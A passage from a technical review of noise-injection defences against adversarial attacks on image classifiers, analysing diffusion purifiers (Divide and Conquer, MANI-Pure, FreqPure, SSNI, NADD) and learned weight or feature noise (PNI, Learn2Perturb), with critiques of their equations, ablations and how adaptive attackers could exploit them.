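An ordinary diffusion model is designed for images with the same noise level at every pixel, so it cannot denoise this mixture directly. Pei and colleagues treat the difference in noise levels as an inpainting problem, the task of filling a hole in an image to match its surroundings.

Between $t_l$ and $t_s$, the method produces the two regions separately at each step. Outside the mask it applies the ordinary forward step to the received image, up to the current time, which gives $x_t^{\text{known}}$. Inside the mask it uses the diffusion model's own output, $x_t^{\text{unknown}}$, computed from the whole image at the previous step. As the text describes it, the method then joins them:

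$$x_t=(1-\mathcal M)\odot x_t^{\text{known}}+\mathcal M\odot x_t^{\text{unknown}} .$$

Once the time reaches $t_s$, both regions carry the same amount of noise and ordinary denoising finishes the job.

"Inpainting" slightly overstates what happens, because the model fills the region from two sources that the attacker has already altered. The first is the region itself, which starts as the attacked image under heavy noise rather than as an empty hole. At $t_l=0.2$, that image still has about 81% of its contrast. The second is the known pixels around the region, which come from the attacked image at every step, perturbation included, under steadily weaker noise.

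Joining two separately produced regions also tends to leave the filled region matching the texture around it but showing the wrong thing. RePaint, the inpainting method the scheme borrows from, deals with this by adding a step's worth of noise to the joined image and denoising it again, about 20 times per step, so that the two regions adjust to each other. This is far too slow for a defence that researchers want to attack with full gradients.

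Pei and colleagues replace the repetitions with one larger jump. They add $U$ steps of noise at once, then return in a single move. Written in the notation above, the model first estimates the noise $\hat\varepsilon$ in $x_{t+U}$ and from it the clean image,

$$\hat x_0=\frac{x_{t+U}-\sqrt{1-a_{t+U}}\;\hat\varepsilon}{\sqrt{a_{t+U}}},$$

and then computes the image at the earlier noise level:

$$x_t=\sqrt{a_t}\,\hat x_0+\sqrt{1-a_t-\sigma^2}\;\hat\varepsilon+\sigma z .$$

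Here $z$ is fresh Gaussian noise and $\sigma$ sets how much of it to add. Each step now needs one extra run of the denoising network, whatever the value of $U$. For a CIFAR-10 image with ten sampling steps and $U=20$, the change cut the time from 64 seconds to 7 and the memory from 27.4 gigabytes to 3.4.

The argument that one large jump can replace many small ones is an intuition backed by example pictures, where $U=10$ already gave a coherent result. The saving still matters for evaluation because an attacker who wants exact gradients has to store every run of the denoising network, and an ordinary graphics card has enough memory for the 3.4 gigabytes required.

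The final prediction is the average of the classifier's outputs over several purified copies. The algorithm rebuilds the mask for each copy from the same received image, so every copy gets the same mask.

### Two inconsistencies in the printed method

The printed equation for joining the regions contradicts the text. It multiplies the known pixels by $\mathcal M$ and the model's output by $1-\mathcal M$, and the pseudo-code does the same. If implemented as printed, the method would keep resetting the bright region to a noised copy of the received image, leaving only weak noise there by time $t_s$, while the diffusion model regenerated the background. This noise placement is close to Pixel Deflection's and the opposite of the one proposed in the paper.

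The swap is probably an error in the paper's text. When Pei and colleagues raised $\tau$, which shrinks the mask, standard accuracy rose steadily, as expected if the strong noise goes inside the mask. If the model were regenerating everything outside the mask, a smaller mask would mean more regeneration, and standard accuracy should have fallen.

Another experiment fits the union reading less well. Removing one block at a time from the union can only shrink the mask or leave it unchanged, so standard accuracy should have held steady or risen, but it fell from 93.16% to 91.66% without the fourth block. The drop is about eight images out of 512, and the mask's shape may matter as well as its size, so this is weak evidence for the literal reading. The released code, rather than the equation, determines what the experiments measured.

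The second inconsistency concerns the threshold, which Pei and colleagues set at around 0.8. Softmax values add up to 1 over the whole image, so at most one pixel per block can exceed 0.8. A CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixels, so the average value is about 0.001. Four blocks could mask at most four of those pixels, and probably fewer, because stretching a coarse grid to image size gives neighbouring pixels similar values. The defence would amount to nearly uniform noise at $t_s$.

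In the reported results, robust accuracy dropped at low thresholds because the strong noise damaged too much content, and at high thresholds because too much of the perturbation survived. The threshold could have these effects only if the masks covered substantial areas, so each map was presumably rescaled, perhaps by dividing it by its maximum as Pixel Deflection does.

The paper does not include such a step. If the rescaling comes after the softmax, a pixel passes when its activation $G_b$ is within 0.22 of the peak. If it replaces the softmax, a pixel passes when its activation exceeds 80% of the peak. For a peak of 10, the cut-offs are 9.78 and 8 respectively. Anyone rebuilding the defence from the paper has to guess which version to use, and could end up with a much larger or smaller mask.

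### What the ablations support

An ablation removes or changes one component of a method to see how much it contributes. Using all four blocks gave the best robust accuracy in this one, which Pei and colleagues ran on CIFAR-10:

| Blocks used for the mask | Standard accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 93.16 | 59.38 |
| Without the first | 92.77 | 58.00 |
| Without the second | 93.16 | 58.00 |
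| Without the third | 93.35 | 57.61 |
| Without the fourth | 91.66 | 58.85 |

They conclude that every block should contribute. All four removals lowered robust accuracy, by 0.5 to 1.8 points, or about three to nine images out of 512. The standard deviation over three runs of the full method was 1.25 points, so the smallest loss could easily be chance and even the largest is not convincing alone. It is mildly encouraging that all four were losses, but the comparisons are not independent because they share a baseline. If the baseline score was high by chance, all four would look like losses.

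The result also raises some doubt about whether the map finds the important region. The first block of a network responds mostly to edges and colours, while the last responds to object parts, so their maps should differ a good deal. Yet dropping either had little effect. The remaining blocks may have covered the same pixels, or the exact location of the strong noise may matter less than having some.

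A more informative experiment would keep the denoiser, both noise levels and the size of the mask fixed, and move the mask to random places or to the darkest part of the map. The reported ablations vary the threshold, the two times and the choice of blocks, but never move the mask in this way. Prakash and colleagues did test random placement, though against attackers unaware of the defence.

### Which region to disturb

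The two schemes differ partly because each addresses half of the problem. Prakash and colleagues keep their noise away from the object to avoid losing it, but don't consider whether the perturbation in the background has much effect on the label. Pei and colleagues look for where a perturbation has the most effect and rely on the denoiser to repair the object. In the twenty-pixel model, the defender needed to know both the signal and the attack's effect in each region, and a heat map of activations measures neither directly.

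The choice of denoiser also explains some of the disagreement. Pixel Deflection uses wavelet shrinkage, which can smooth an image but, unlike a diffusion model, cannot redraw a damaged face, so sparing the object made sense. In the twenty-pixel model, erasing the strong region helped only if the denoiser restored more than 80% of that region's signal. This is demanding, but perhaps realistic for a good generative model with most of the image to work from.

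Results on ImageNet suggest that the restoration works, at least without an attack. Pei and colleagues measured a standard accuracy of 74.5% with $t_l=0.4$ and $t_s=0.2$, compared with 74.0% for uniform noise at 0.2 and 61.7% at 0.4. Doubling the noise time inside the mask did not measurably reduce accuracy, while doubling it everywhere lowered accuracy by 12 points. Either the model restored the bright region well or the mask was small, and the threshold of 0.8 is not enough to tell which.

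Results were less favourable on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, where standard accuracy was 90.0%, compared with 92.6% for uniform noise at 0.2. A plausible reason is that the wall around a digit gives no clue to which digit it is, whereas a dog's body gives many clues to what its head looks like. Pei and colleagues still report higher robust accuracy than with uniform noise on all three datasets under PGD with EOT.

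The attention map may contribute little to that gain. The scheme also uses more noise than DiffPure in part of the image and repeatedly pulls the rest back towards the received image. These two features may be enough on their own, and a defence could use both without choosing a region. *NADD* adds more noise throughout the diffusion process, without sparing any part of the image, then applies what it calls a ring proximity correction to keep the result close to the original. It reports that the extra noise improves robustness.

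Another paper from the same group casts doubt on choosing regions at all. In *Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification from the Perspective of the Frequency Domain*, Pei, Ma and colleagues (2025) argue that pixels give too little information about how the perturbation is distributed, so purifying them often damages normal content. They split the image by frequency instead. *MANI-Pure* also chooses its targets by frequency, though it groups Divide and Conquer with other attempts at precise noise placement.

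*AMRM-Pure* (2026) purifies images with an "Attentive Mask Reconstruction Model" and aims to preserve the semantic relationships among patches. It criticises earlier purifiers for concentrating on the gap between adversarial and clean images while neglecting how the parts of a single image fit together. An example of this fault is a filled region that matches its surroundings in texture but shows the wrong thing.

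### How an attacker can influence the map

Both schemes compute their map from the attacked image. Prakash and colleagues recognised the danger in this, so they average over five classes. They found that a successful attack tends to leave the rest of the top five in place, and that in 38% of cases the wrong label was the network's second choice for the clean image. If the network mistakes an Indian elephant for an African one, the map will still cover the elephant.

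However, the averaging gives limited protection. Each class has half the weight of the one above it, so the top class accounts for 16/31 of the total, just over half. An attacker who forces an unrelated label could therefore pull the map towards whatever in the image most resembles that label. The 38% figure also comes from attacks in which any wrong label counted as a success, and Athalye and Carlini easily forced random ones.

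Tan, Renkhoff and colleagues (2023), in *NoiseCAM*, measured how far such maps move under attack. They used VGG-16, an older ImageNet classifier, and a related kind of heat map that weights features by their gradients. For each image, they compared the original's heat map with those of an adversarial version and a version with Gaussian noise of the same mean and standard deviation. The attack moved the maps further than the noise did, and the shift was generally larger in deeper layers.

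The size of the effect is less clear. Tan and colleagues call a layer compromised if its map moves further than the median movement under Gaussian noise. The probability that a layer was compromised ranged from about 40% to 80%, depending on the strength of the attack. Gaussian noise itself exceeds this median half the time, so the 80% figure is evidence of extra movement but the 40% figure is not. Oddly, perturbations scaled down to a quarter of their original strength moved the maps more than those scaled up two or four times.

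Their attack tool, DLFuzz, is also unusual because it looks for perturbations that both change the label and activate chosen units in the network. It may therefore move activation maps further than PGD would. This could make their results a poor guide to how Divide and Conquer would perform against PGD. The results are still relevant, though, because an attacker who knew about the mask would want to add a similar activation term to the attack.

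Tan and colleagues use the shift to detect attacks. Their method, NoiseCAM, computes two heat maps of the same layer. One gives each channel a single weight for the whole image, and the other weights every location separately. The first map shows the object and scattered responses to the perturbation, while the second shows mostly the object. Subtracting the location weights from the channel weights leaves a map of the scattered responses, and the detector flags the image if these form more than three clusters. In the examples shown, the map contained responses for an adversarial image but was blank for the original and for Gaussian noise. The attacks in the evaluation did not try to avoid the detector, so NoiseCAM has passed only the sort of test that Pixel Deflection passed before it was re-tested.

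The mask in Divide and Conquer should be harder for an attacker to change in some respects. It does not depend on the predicted class, and the early blocks it uses respond to edges, which a change of eight brightness levels barely alters. Taking the union also makes pixels harder to remove from the mask, because the attacker has to push them below the threshold in all four blocks. Adding a pixel only requires pushing it above the threshold in one block.

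Rescaling by the maximum, if the experiments did that, would create a weakness. Suppose the object's pixels score between 0.8 and 1 in some block, and the attacker raises one spot in the background to 1.25. After rescaling, that spot scores 1 and the old peak scores 0.8, so the whole object drops out of that block's mask. Repeating this in every block would leave the object with only weak noise. The attacker could also lower the peak by a fifth, which would add every pixel that used to score above 0.64 to the mask and make the defence regenerate more of the image than intended. Neither the block ablation nor the NoiseCAM measurements show whether a perturbation of 8/255 can do either while also changing the label.

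Ordinary gradients would not lead to such an attack, because the threshold turns a smooth map into zeros and ones. Its derivative is zero almost everywhere, so it gives PGD no information about how to move the mask, even when PGD differentiates exactly through every denoising step. Pei and colleagues discuss gradients through the denoising process when they describe their attacks, but they mention no substitute for the threshold. An attacker using BPDA could supply one, such as a smooth S-shaped curve.

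## Noise set from the image's own statistics

A noise map built from a classifier's activations depends on the network that the attack is designed to disturb. Two newer purifiers set the noise from measurements of the image instead, without using the classifier. *MANI-Pure* varies the noise from pixel to pixel using the image's frequency content. Sun and colleagues' method adds equally strong noise at every pixel but adjusts the strength for each image.

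### From a spectrum to a noise map

The discrete Fourier transform rewrites an image as a sum of waves. Low-frequency waves describe broad changes, such as a bright sky above dark ground, and high-frequency waves describe changes from one pixel to the next. Each wave has a magnitude (its strength) and a phase (the position of its crests).

MANI, the noise module of *MANI-Pure*, sorts the frequencies of the received image into bands and gives each band a weight. If $A(u,v)$ is the magnitude at frequency $(u,v)$ and $B_i$ is a band, the average magnitude and the weight are

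$$M_i=\frac{1}{|B_i|}\sum_{(u,v)\in B_i}A(u,v),\qquad w_i=\frac{1}{M_i^{\gamma}+c},$$

where the small constant $c$ prevents division by zero. An inverse Fourier transform turns the weights into a noise map $W$ with one value per pixel, and the forward step of the diffusion process becomes

$$x_t=\sqrt{a_t}\,x+\sqrt{1-a_t}\;(W\odot\varepsilon).$$

Uniform noise is the case where $W$ equals 1 everywhere.

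Natural images have most of their magnitude at low frequencies, so the high bands receive the largest weights. The exponent $\gamma$ controls how much the weights differ between bands. If one band has 10 times the magnitude of another, its weight is 10 times smaller at $\gamma=1$ and 63 times smaller at $\gamma=1.8$. The pseudo-code puts the constant inside the power, as $(M_i+c)^{-\gamma}$, which matters only where the magnitude is close to zero.

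The idea resembles the twenty-pixel model's rule of adding noise where the picture is weak relative to the attack, applied to frequency bands instead of regions. But the last two steps, the inverse transform and the pixel-by-pixel multiplication, do not implement it.

### Why the noise has a flat spectrum

*MANI-Pure* describes its noise as "frequency-targeted", and the project page for *MANI-Pure* repeats the phrase. To check this, take the Fourier transform of the noise $N=W\odot\varepsilon$. Number the pixels $p$, and let $\theta_p$ be the angle of the wave $(u,v)$ at pixel $p$. Then

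$$\hat N(u,v)=\sum_p W_p\,\varepsilon_p\,e^{-i\theta_p},$$

and the expected power at that frequency is

$$\mathbb E\,|\hat N(u,v)|^2=\sum_{p,q}W_pW_q\,\mathbb E[\varepsilon_p\varepsilon_q]\,e^{-i(\theta_p-\theta_q)}=\sum_p W_p^2 .$$

Because the noise values at different pixels are independent, only the terms with $p=q$ remain in the double sum, and in those the wave factor is 1. The result does not depend on $u$ or $v$, so every frequency receives the same expected power for any map the defender fixes before drawing the noise.

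A row of four pixels with map values 2, 1, 1 and 0 shows why. The lowest frequency component is the sum of the noise, $2\varepsilon_1+\varepsilon_2+\varepsilon_3$. The highest alternates the signs, giving $2\varepsilon_1-\varepsilon_2+\varepsilon_3$. Both have a variance of 6, because flipping the sign of a random value does not change its variance.

The printed formula makes the noise stronger in some places than in others, but no stronger at high frequencies than at low ones. To shape the spectrum, the defender would have to filter the noise by transforming $\varepsilon$, multiplying each frequency by the weight for its band, and transforming back. The expected power at each frequency would then be proportional to $w_i^2$. This is easy to do, but diffusion models normally train on noise with a flat spectrum. Filtered noise would differ from what the denoiser was trained on, so the denoiser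 might remove broad light and shade from the image as if it were noise.

### What the map looks like

The inverse transform is also hard to take literally, because the band weights come only from the magnitudes, and position is recorded in the phases. If we shift a photograph sideways, wrapping it around at the edge, the object moves but the magnitudes and the map stay the same.

Because all the weights are positive, the waves in the inverse transform all peak at the first pixel and partly cancel elsewhere. The map is therefore largest at the corner of every image, or at the centre if the software moves the origin there. When $\gamma$ is 0, every band has the same weight, and the inverse transform is a single bright pixel on a black background rather than the uniform noise that equal weights ought to restore.

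Unequal frequency weights spread the noise out, but not very far. The brightest pixel's share of the noise power is the square of the average weight divided by the average of the squared weights. If half the frequencies had a weight of 1 and the other half a weight of 3, that pixel would still hold 80% of the power.

The implementation may well do something else. It could multiply the image's own spectrum, phases included, by the weights before transforming back. That would produce a filtered copy of the image, bright along edges and in texture, and its absolute values could give a sensible noise map. The published purified images fit this reading to some extent, because they changed least in smooth backgrounds and most around detail, but any denoiser would have a similar effect. The noise would have a flat spectrum with either map, and only the experiments' code could show which one was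 used.

The formulas also do not require the average of $W^2$ to equal 1, so MANI could add much less or much more total noise than the uniform baseline at the same $t$. A fair control would rescale the map so that its average square is 1, then randomly shuffle its values among the pixels. The shuffled map would have the same total noise and the same flat spectrum, so any remaining advantage of the real map would come from where it places the noise.

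### FreqPure and the sweeps

The part of *MANI-Pure* that does treat frequencies differently is FreqPure, the frequency-domain purifier by Pei, Ma and colleagues mentioned earlier. It works in the reverse process. At each denoising step it takes the diffusion model's current image, with magnitudes $A_t$ and phases $\Phi_t$, and merges it with the received image, with magnitudes $A_x$ and phases $\Phi_x$:

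$$A'=\mathcal H A_x+(1-\mathcal H)A_t,\qquad \Phi'=\mathcal H\,\Pi_\delta(\Phi_t,\Phi_x)+(1-\mathcal H)\,\Phi_t .$$

The filter $\mathcal H$ keeps low frequencies and blocks high ones, and $\Pi_\delta$ clips each phase to within $\delta$ of the received image's phase. The broad layout therefore comes from the received image, and the diffusion model supplies the fine detail. The argument for this split is that attacks hardly change low-frequency magnitudes but disturb phases at all frequencies.

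The printed algorithm needs repair before anyone could run it. It computes the noisy image with MANI, but the next line starts the reverse process from pure Gaussian noise, which would discard MANI's output. That line is probably left over from the standard algorithm for generating images.

The experiments used CLIP, a network trained to match images with text, as the classifier. The diffusion settings were 100 forward steps and five denoising steps, except for DiffPure, which used 100. Adding MANI to four purifiers changed standard accuracy on CIFAR-10 as follows:

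| Purifier | Without MANI (%) | With MANI (%) | Gain, in images out of 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 86.52 | 87.72 | 6 |
| DDPM++ | 86.33 | 87.30 | 5 |
| Lee and Kim's | 81.45 | 85.55 | 21 |
| FreqPure | 91.77 | 94.14 | 12 |

All four improved, and robust accuracy rose too. FreqPure contributes more than MANI, as it scores about five points above DiffPure without the noise map. Similarity to the clean image, where 1 means identical, is 0.834 for DiffPure, 0.917 for FreqPure and 0.927 for the two modules together, which also suggests that FreqPure contributes more.

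A separate ablation in *MANI-Pure* appears to mix two baselines. Its row with neither module repeats the DiffPure figures, while its row with MANI alone repeats those for DDPM++ with MANI. The table above is a better comparison because each row shows the same purifier with and without MANI.

We would also expect higher standard accuracy if MANI simply added less noise. With both modules, standard accuracy was within 0.59 points of the undefended classifier's, so the noise did very little harm. The sweep over $\gamma$ is ambiguous in the same way, because a larger $\gamma$ shrinks the weight of every band whose magnitude exceeds 1, which changes the amount of noise as well as its placement. As $\gamma$ increased from 1.0, both accuracies rose and then fell, with the best standard accuracy at 1.6 and the best compromise at 1.8. Eight bands gave the best results overall.

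### Are attacks high-frequency?

MANI's weights are based on the assumption that perturbations are mainly at high frequencies. To support this, *MANI-Pure* plots the spectra of clean and adversarial images, which agree at low and middle frequencies and diverge at high ones. It also plots the perturbations of several common attacks and finds them concentrated at high frequencies to differing degrees.

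The first plot is weaker evidence than it looks, because a perturbation equally strong at every frequency would produce the same pattern. On CIFAR-10, moving each pixel up or down at random by 8/255 adds a magnitude of about 1 at every frequency ($0.031\times32$). Suppose, for illustration, that the image's own magnitudes fall from 60 at the lowest frequencies to 3 at the highest. The perturbation is then less than 2% of the image's magnitude at the lowest frequencies and a third of it at the highest.

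The second plot is more relevant, but the frequencies a perturbation occupies depend on the network under attack. *MANI-Pure* cites Yin and colleagues (2019), *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, for the link with high frequencies. Yin and colleagues also warned that adversarial examples are not strictly high-frequency. Perturbations against an ordinary network tended towards high frequencies, while those against a network trained on noisy images were concentrated at low ones. Maiya and colleagues (2021), in *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, concluded that the pattern depends on the dataset and found large differences between CIFAR-10 and datasets derived from ImageNet.

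The result for noise-trained networks matters most here because a purifier that adds Gaussian noise and then removes it also weakens high-frequency changes. An attacker who computes gradients through the whole defence will probably find a smoother perturbation than one who attacks the classifier alone. An $\ell_\infty$ budget doesn't prevent this. A pattern that raises or lowers the values of whole blocks of 64 pixels together by 8/255 has the same Euclidean length as a fine checkerboard of the same amplitude, and both satisfy the budget.

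FreqPure gives such an attacker an obvious opening because it copies the low-frequency magnitudes of the received image back in at every step. In the notation of the twenty-pixel model, the surviving fraction $k_i$ is 1 for any part of the perturbation that lies in those magnitudes. Only experiments can show how much damage an attacker can do there. Attacks on undefended classifiers barely change these magnitudes, but that doesn't settle the question, because an attacker facing no defence has no reason to prefer them.

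Like the activation maps, MANI's noise map is computed from the attacked image. Suppose a perturbation of 8/255 has all its energy in the top quarter of frequencies, where it adds a magnitude of about 2. If the image's own magnitude there is also 2 and the phases are unrelated, the combined magnitude is roughly 2.8. At $\gamma=1.8$, this increase lowers the weight of the attacked bands by 46%. PGD can exploit this effect without approximating any step, because every step from the magnitudes to the map is differentiable.

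### One noise level per image

Sun and colleagues call their method Sample-specific Score-aware Noise Injection (SSNI). They start from a few CIFAR-10 images for which DiffPure's usual 100 forward steps are a poor choice. The classifier mistook one purified image of a dog for a frog after 100 steps, but recognised the dog after 60. For another image, 100 steps left too much of the perturbation in place.

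Such examples are suggestive at best. Purification is random, so the same image at the same setting can get different labels on different runs, and picking the best level after seeing the labels will produce apparent improvements by luck. Repeating each setting many times per image would show whether the best level really differs.

SSNI uses the score, the vector that guides each denoising step, to choose the noise level without knowing the label. The score is short near the peaks of the distribution of clean images and tends to be longer further out, so its length, the score norm, can serve as a rough measure of distance from clean data. Sun and colleagues attacked a batch of CIFAR-10 images with PGD and EOT at budgets from 0 to 8/255 and found that the norm grew with the budget.

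The network that estimates the score also needs a noise level as input, and different levels give different norms. SSNI therefore averages the score over noise levels drawn evenly between 0 and 20 of the 1,000 steps, a quantity called the expected perturbation score, and takes the length of the average:

$$g(x)=\Big\|\,\mathbb E_{t\sim U(0,20)}\,\nabla_x\log p_t(x)\Big\| .$$

The score is averaged across noise levels before its norm is taken, so the parts that point in varying directions cancel and the consistent part remains. When Sun and colleagues used the norm at a single noise level instead, standard accuracy still improved but robust accuracy fell slightly.

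They tried two rules for turning $g$ into a number of forward steps. The linear rule is

$$t(x)=\frac{g(x)-g_{\min}}{g_{\max}-g_{\min}}\,t^*+b,$$

where $t^*$ is DiffPure's fixed setting, and $g_{\min}$ and $g_{\max}$ are the smallest and largest norms among 5,000 clean training images and $x$ itself. The sigmoid rule is

$$t(x)=\frac{t^*+b}{1+e^{-(g(x)-\mu)/\tau}},$$

where $\mu$ is the average norm of the clean images and $\tau$ controls how sharply the level rises. Without the bias $b$, neither rule could ever exceed $t^*$, and some attacked images need more than that.

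### One image through the formulas

The norms in this example are invented. Suppose the 5,000 clean images have norms between 150 and 250, with an average of 200. Take $t^*=100$ and $b=0$, and set $\tau=20$, the value that Sun and colleagues chose. A clean photograph has a norm of 190. Under the sigmoid rule it gets

$$t=\frac{100}{1+e^{-(190-200)/20}}=\frac{100}{1+e^{0.5}}\approx 38\ \text{steps}.$$

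If an attack raises the image's norm to 240, the exponent becomes $-2$ and $t$ rises to 88. The last column of the table below gives the standard deviation of the noise under the usual schedule. On the same scale, a perturbation of 8/255 is 0.063.

| Image | Norm | Linear rule (steps) | Sigmoid rule (steps) | Noise under sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean photograph | 190 | 40 | 38 | 0.13 |
| Average clean image | 200 | 50 | 50 | 0.17 |
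| Attacked photograph | 240 | 90 | 88 | 0.29 |
| Attacked, norm held down | 210 | 60 | 62 | 0.21 |

The sigmoid formula gives an average clean image half of DiffPure's steps, whatever the norms are. SSNI with no bias therefore adds less noise to clean images on average, so its higher standard accuracy is expected. With DiffPure and the same classifier, the sigmoid rule raised standard accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 89.7% to 93.3%, while robust accuracy stayed about the same. A uniform scheme with 50 or 60 steps would also have raised standard accuracy, so the useful comparison is how much robustness each scheme loses for its gain in accuracy.

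The sweep over $\tau$ comes close to comparing adaptive noise with uniform noise. As $\tau$ grows, the exponent shrinks towards zero and the number of steps for every image approaches $(t^*+b)/2$, which is uniform noise. Sun and colleagues found that standard accuracy hardly changed with $\tau$, while robust accuracy peaked at $\tau = 20$. These results are consistent with the lower average noise accounting for most of the gain on clean images, and the choice of noise per image recovering robustness that would otherwise be lost. A run with a very large $\tau$ would test this directly.

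The bias adds the same number of steps to every image in the linear rule, but in the sigmoid rule it raises the maximum number of steps, so with $b=20$ the attacked photograph gains 18 steps and the clean one gains 7. Sun and colleagues write that the choice of bias makes no significant difference, but on CIFAR-10 robust accuracy under the sigmoid rule rose by about four points between $b=0$ and $b=30$, while standard accuracy fell by about one. On ImageNet, robust accuracy peaked at $b=50$ and then declined. Raising the bias therefore involves the same trade-off as raising $t^*$.

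They also prove that SSNI can produce every purified image that a fixed noise level can, and sometimes more. The same is true of any rule that includes a constant level as a special case, so the proof does not show that the score norm picks a good level. An unattacked image with a lot of fine texture might also have a high norm, and the rule would then blur it unnecessarily.

Computing the norm takes extra time. The sigmoid rule increased DiffPure's time per image from 3.9 to 4.5 seconds on CIFAR-10 and from 9.0 to 14.4 seconds on ImageNet. Sun and colleagues' term "lightweight" understates the ImageNet increase, which is about 60%. A similar amount of added time was only a 16% increase for Lee and Kim's much slower purifier.

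### Keeping the score norm low

An attacker who knows about SSNI can look for a perturbation that fools the classifier and also keeps the score norm low, so that SSNI adds less noise. In the invented example, holding the norm at 210 instead of 240 cuts the noise from 88 steps to 62. This reduces the noise at each pixel from four and a half times the size of the perturbation to a little over three times.

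Sun and colleagues included the reweighting in their attack, which recomputes the noise level for the current image at each PGD step and then averages the gradient over EOT draws at that level. Its objective is only the classification loss. DDPM sampling, which they use, has whole-number noise levels, so a gradient would not normally pass through the choice of $t$. The attack therefore accounts for the noise level an image receives but does not optimise the image to lower it. The example commands in the code repository, tmlr-group's *SSNI*, set the number of PGD steps, EOT draws and denoising steps, but include no weight for the score norm.

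A stronger attack would maximise

$$L\big(f(\text{purified }x)\,,y\big)-\lambda\,g(x),$$

trying several values of $\lambda$. The norm comes from an ordinary neural network, so its gradient is available, at the cost of more network runs per step. The attacker would have to average over noise levels to estimate $g$ reliably, as the defender does.

How much this would lower robust accuracy depends on whether surviving purification conflicts with keeping the norm low. If every perturbation that survives purification also raises the norm, the attacker gains little. The measured link between norm and budget does not establish this, because the attack in that experiment had no reason to keep the norm low. Like the evidence on frequency, it shows only how ordinary perturbations behave.

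The sigmoid rule limits the damage. To get fewer than $(t^*+b)/2$ steps, an attacked image must have a lower norm than the average clean one. If the attacker could match that average but not go below it, SSNI would protect about as well as uniform noise at half strength. The linear rule is more exposed because, with no bias, an image whose norm is below those of all 5,000 reference images gets zero steps and goes to the classifier unpurified. A positive bias guarantees a minimum number of steps but also adds noise to clean images.

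### More noise without choosing where

*NADD* is a uniform scheme because its forward noise has the same strength at every pixel and for every image. Its best setting on CIFAR-10 adds noise with a standard deviation of 16 without scaling down the pixel values. On the usual pixel scale from −1 to 1, this noise is about 47 times as strong relative to the image as DiffPure's, so little more than the broadest areas of light and shade could survive it.

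The picture returns through the ring proximity correction. The method first sets a target $\bar x=x+u$, where $x$ is the received image and $u$ is a random offset whose length lies between a chosen minimum and maximum. Each reverse step then reduces to a weighted average:

$$\hat x_{t_i}=(1-w_i)\,(\text{ordinary denoising step})+w_i\,\bar x .$$

The weight $w_i$ shrinks as the noise level falls and drops to zero below a cut-off, where ordinary denoising takes over. The offset is meant to keep the result from matching the attacked image exactly, but the cut-off is essential because the target still contains the whole perturbation. When the correction ran to the end, the model rebuilt the perturbation and robust accuracy was close to zero. The best cut-off against $\ell_\infty$ attacks was a noise level of 0.585.

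In *NADD*, raising the forward noise from 0.5 to 32 barely affected standard accuracy, which indicates that the picture does not have to survive the noise. The trade-off between keeping the picture and removing the attack now depends largely on the cut-off. A higher cut-off lowered standard accuracy and, against $\ell_\infty$ attacks, raised robust accuracy. The correction could follow a map or a score norm, as the noise does in the other schemes, but the published version treats all pixels and all images alike.

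## Noise placed inside the network

Noise can be added inside the classifier, either to its weights or to the feature maps passed between layers. No denoiser follows, so the later layers have to learn to work with the noise. The network draws fresh noise each time it runs, in training and in use. Some schemes learn during training how strong the noise should be in each layer, channel or single feature, while others set it by a fixed rule.

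### Parametric Noise Injection

An early scheme with a learned noise level was Parametric Noise Injection (PNI). Rakin, He and Fan (2018) released it as a preprint, and He, Rakin and Fan (2019) presented it under the same title, *Parametric Noise Injection*, at CVPR, a computer vision conference. In its main version, the network replaces each weight $v_i$ of a layer with

$$\tilde v_i=v_i+\alpha\,s\,\varepsilon_i ,\qquad \varepsilon_i\sim\mathcal N(0,1),$$

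where $s$ is the standard deviation of that layer's weights and $\alpha$ is a scale that training adjusts along with them. Each layer has its own $\alpha$, starting at 0.25, so the noise begins a quarter as large as the spread of the weights.

Ordinary training drives $\alpha$ towards zero. For small noise, the average loss is approximately

$$\mathbb E[L]\approx L(v)+\tfrac12\,\alpha^2s^2\sum_i\frac{\partial^2L}{\partial v_i^2}.$$

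The loss curves upwards near a good set of weights, so the sum is positive and lowering $\alpha$ lowers the loss. In a 20-layer network for CIFAR-10, every $\alpha$ ended below 0.01 and PGD cut accuracy to zero.

Rakin and colleagues therefore combined the noise with adversarial training, the method of Mądry and colleagues in which a network learns from images that an attack has just altered. The combined objective is a min-max problem:

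$$\min_{v,\alpha}\ \mathbb E\Big[\tfrac12L(f(x),y)+\tfrac12\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}L(f(x+\delta),y)\Big].$$

Training approximates the inner maximum with seven steps of PGD against the noisy network. A perturbation computed for one draw of the noise is less effective under the next, so noise can lower the second term while raising the first. When Rakin and colleagues computed the training attacks without noise, the two terms no longer balanced. One layer's $\alpha$ reached 5.9, and accuracy under PGD was only 18%.

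With noise in the training attacks, the first five convolutional layers kept scales between 0.05 and 0.77, and the other fifteen layers ended at 0.033 or less. Training had therefore chosen an uneven placement, with most of the noise near the input. The results on the 20-layer network, at a budget of 8/255, were:

| Training | Standard accuracy (%) | Accuracy under PGD (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Weight noise only | 92.1 | 0.0 |
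| Adversarial training only | 83.8 | 39.1 |
| Both | 84.9 | 45.9 |
| Both, with noise switched off in use | 85.5 | 31.5 |

Compared with adversarial training alone, the noise raised accuracy under PGD by 6.8 points and standard accuracy by about one point. Noise on the feature maps or input gave slightly lower accuracy under PGD, at 43% to 44%.

The project's code page, *CVPR 2019 PNI* (2019), also gives results for finer noise scales. Using one scale per channel instead of one per layer raised accuracy under PGD to 48.4% and standard accuracy to 85.2%. Using one per weight raised accuracy under PGD to 49.1% but cut standard accuracy to 80.7%, so the per-channel result is more encouraging.

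### Keeping learned noise from shrinking

Jeddi, Shafiee and colleagues (2020) objected in *Learn2Perturb* that PNI's noise still shrinks during training, even with adversarial training. They plotted the average noise parameter during training, and PNI's fell close to zero. The layer scales above fit this on average, although the early layers are an exception. Dziedzic and Krishnan had the same problem when they tried to learn the noise levels of RobustNet, which adds noise to the feature maps. The learned levels were usually too low, and the network became much less robust.

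Learn2Perturb adds noise to feature maps and learns a separate standard deviation $\theta$ for every feature. Three measures keep the noise up. A floor stops any $\theta$ from falling below a set minimum. Training alternates between the weights, with the noise held fixed, and the noise, with the weights held fixed. And the loss includes the term

$$-\gamma\,\frac{\sqrt\theta}{\tau},$$

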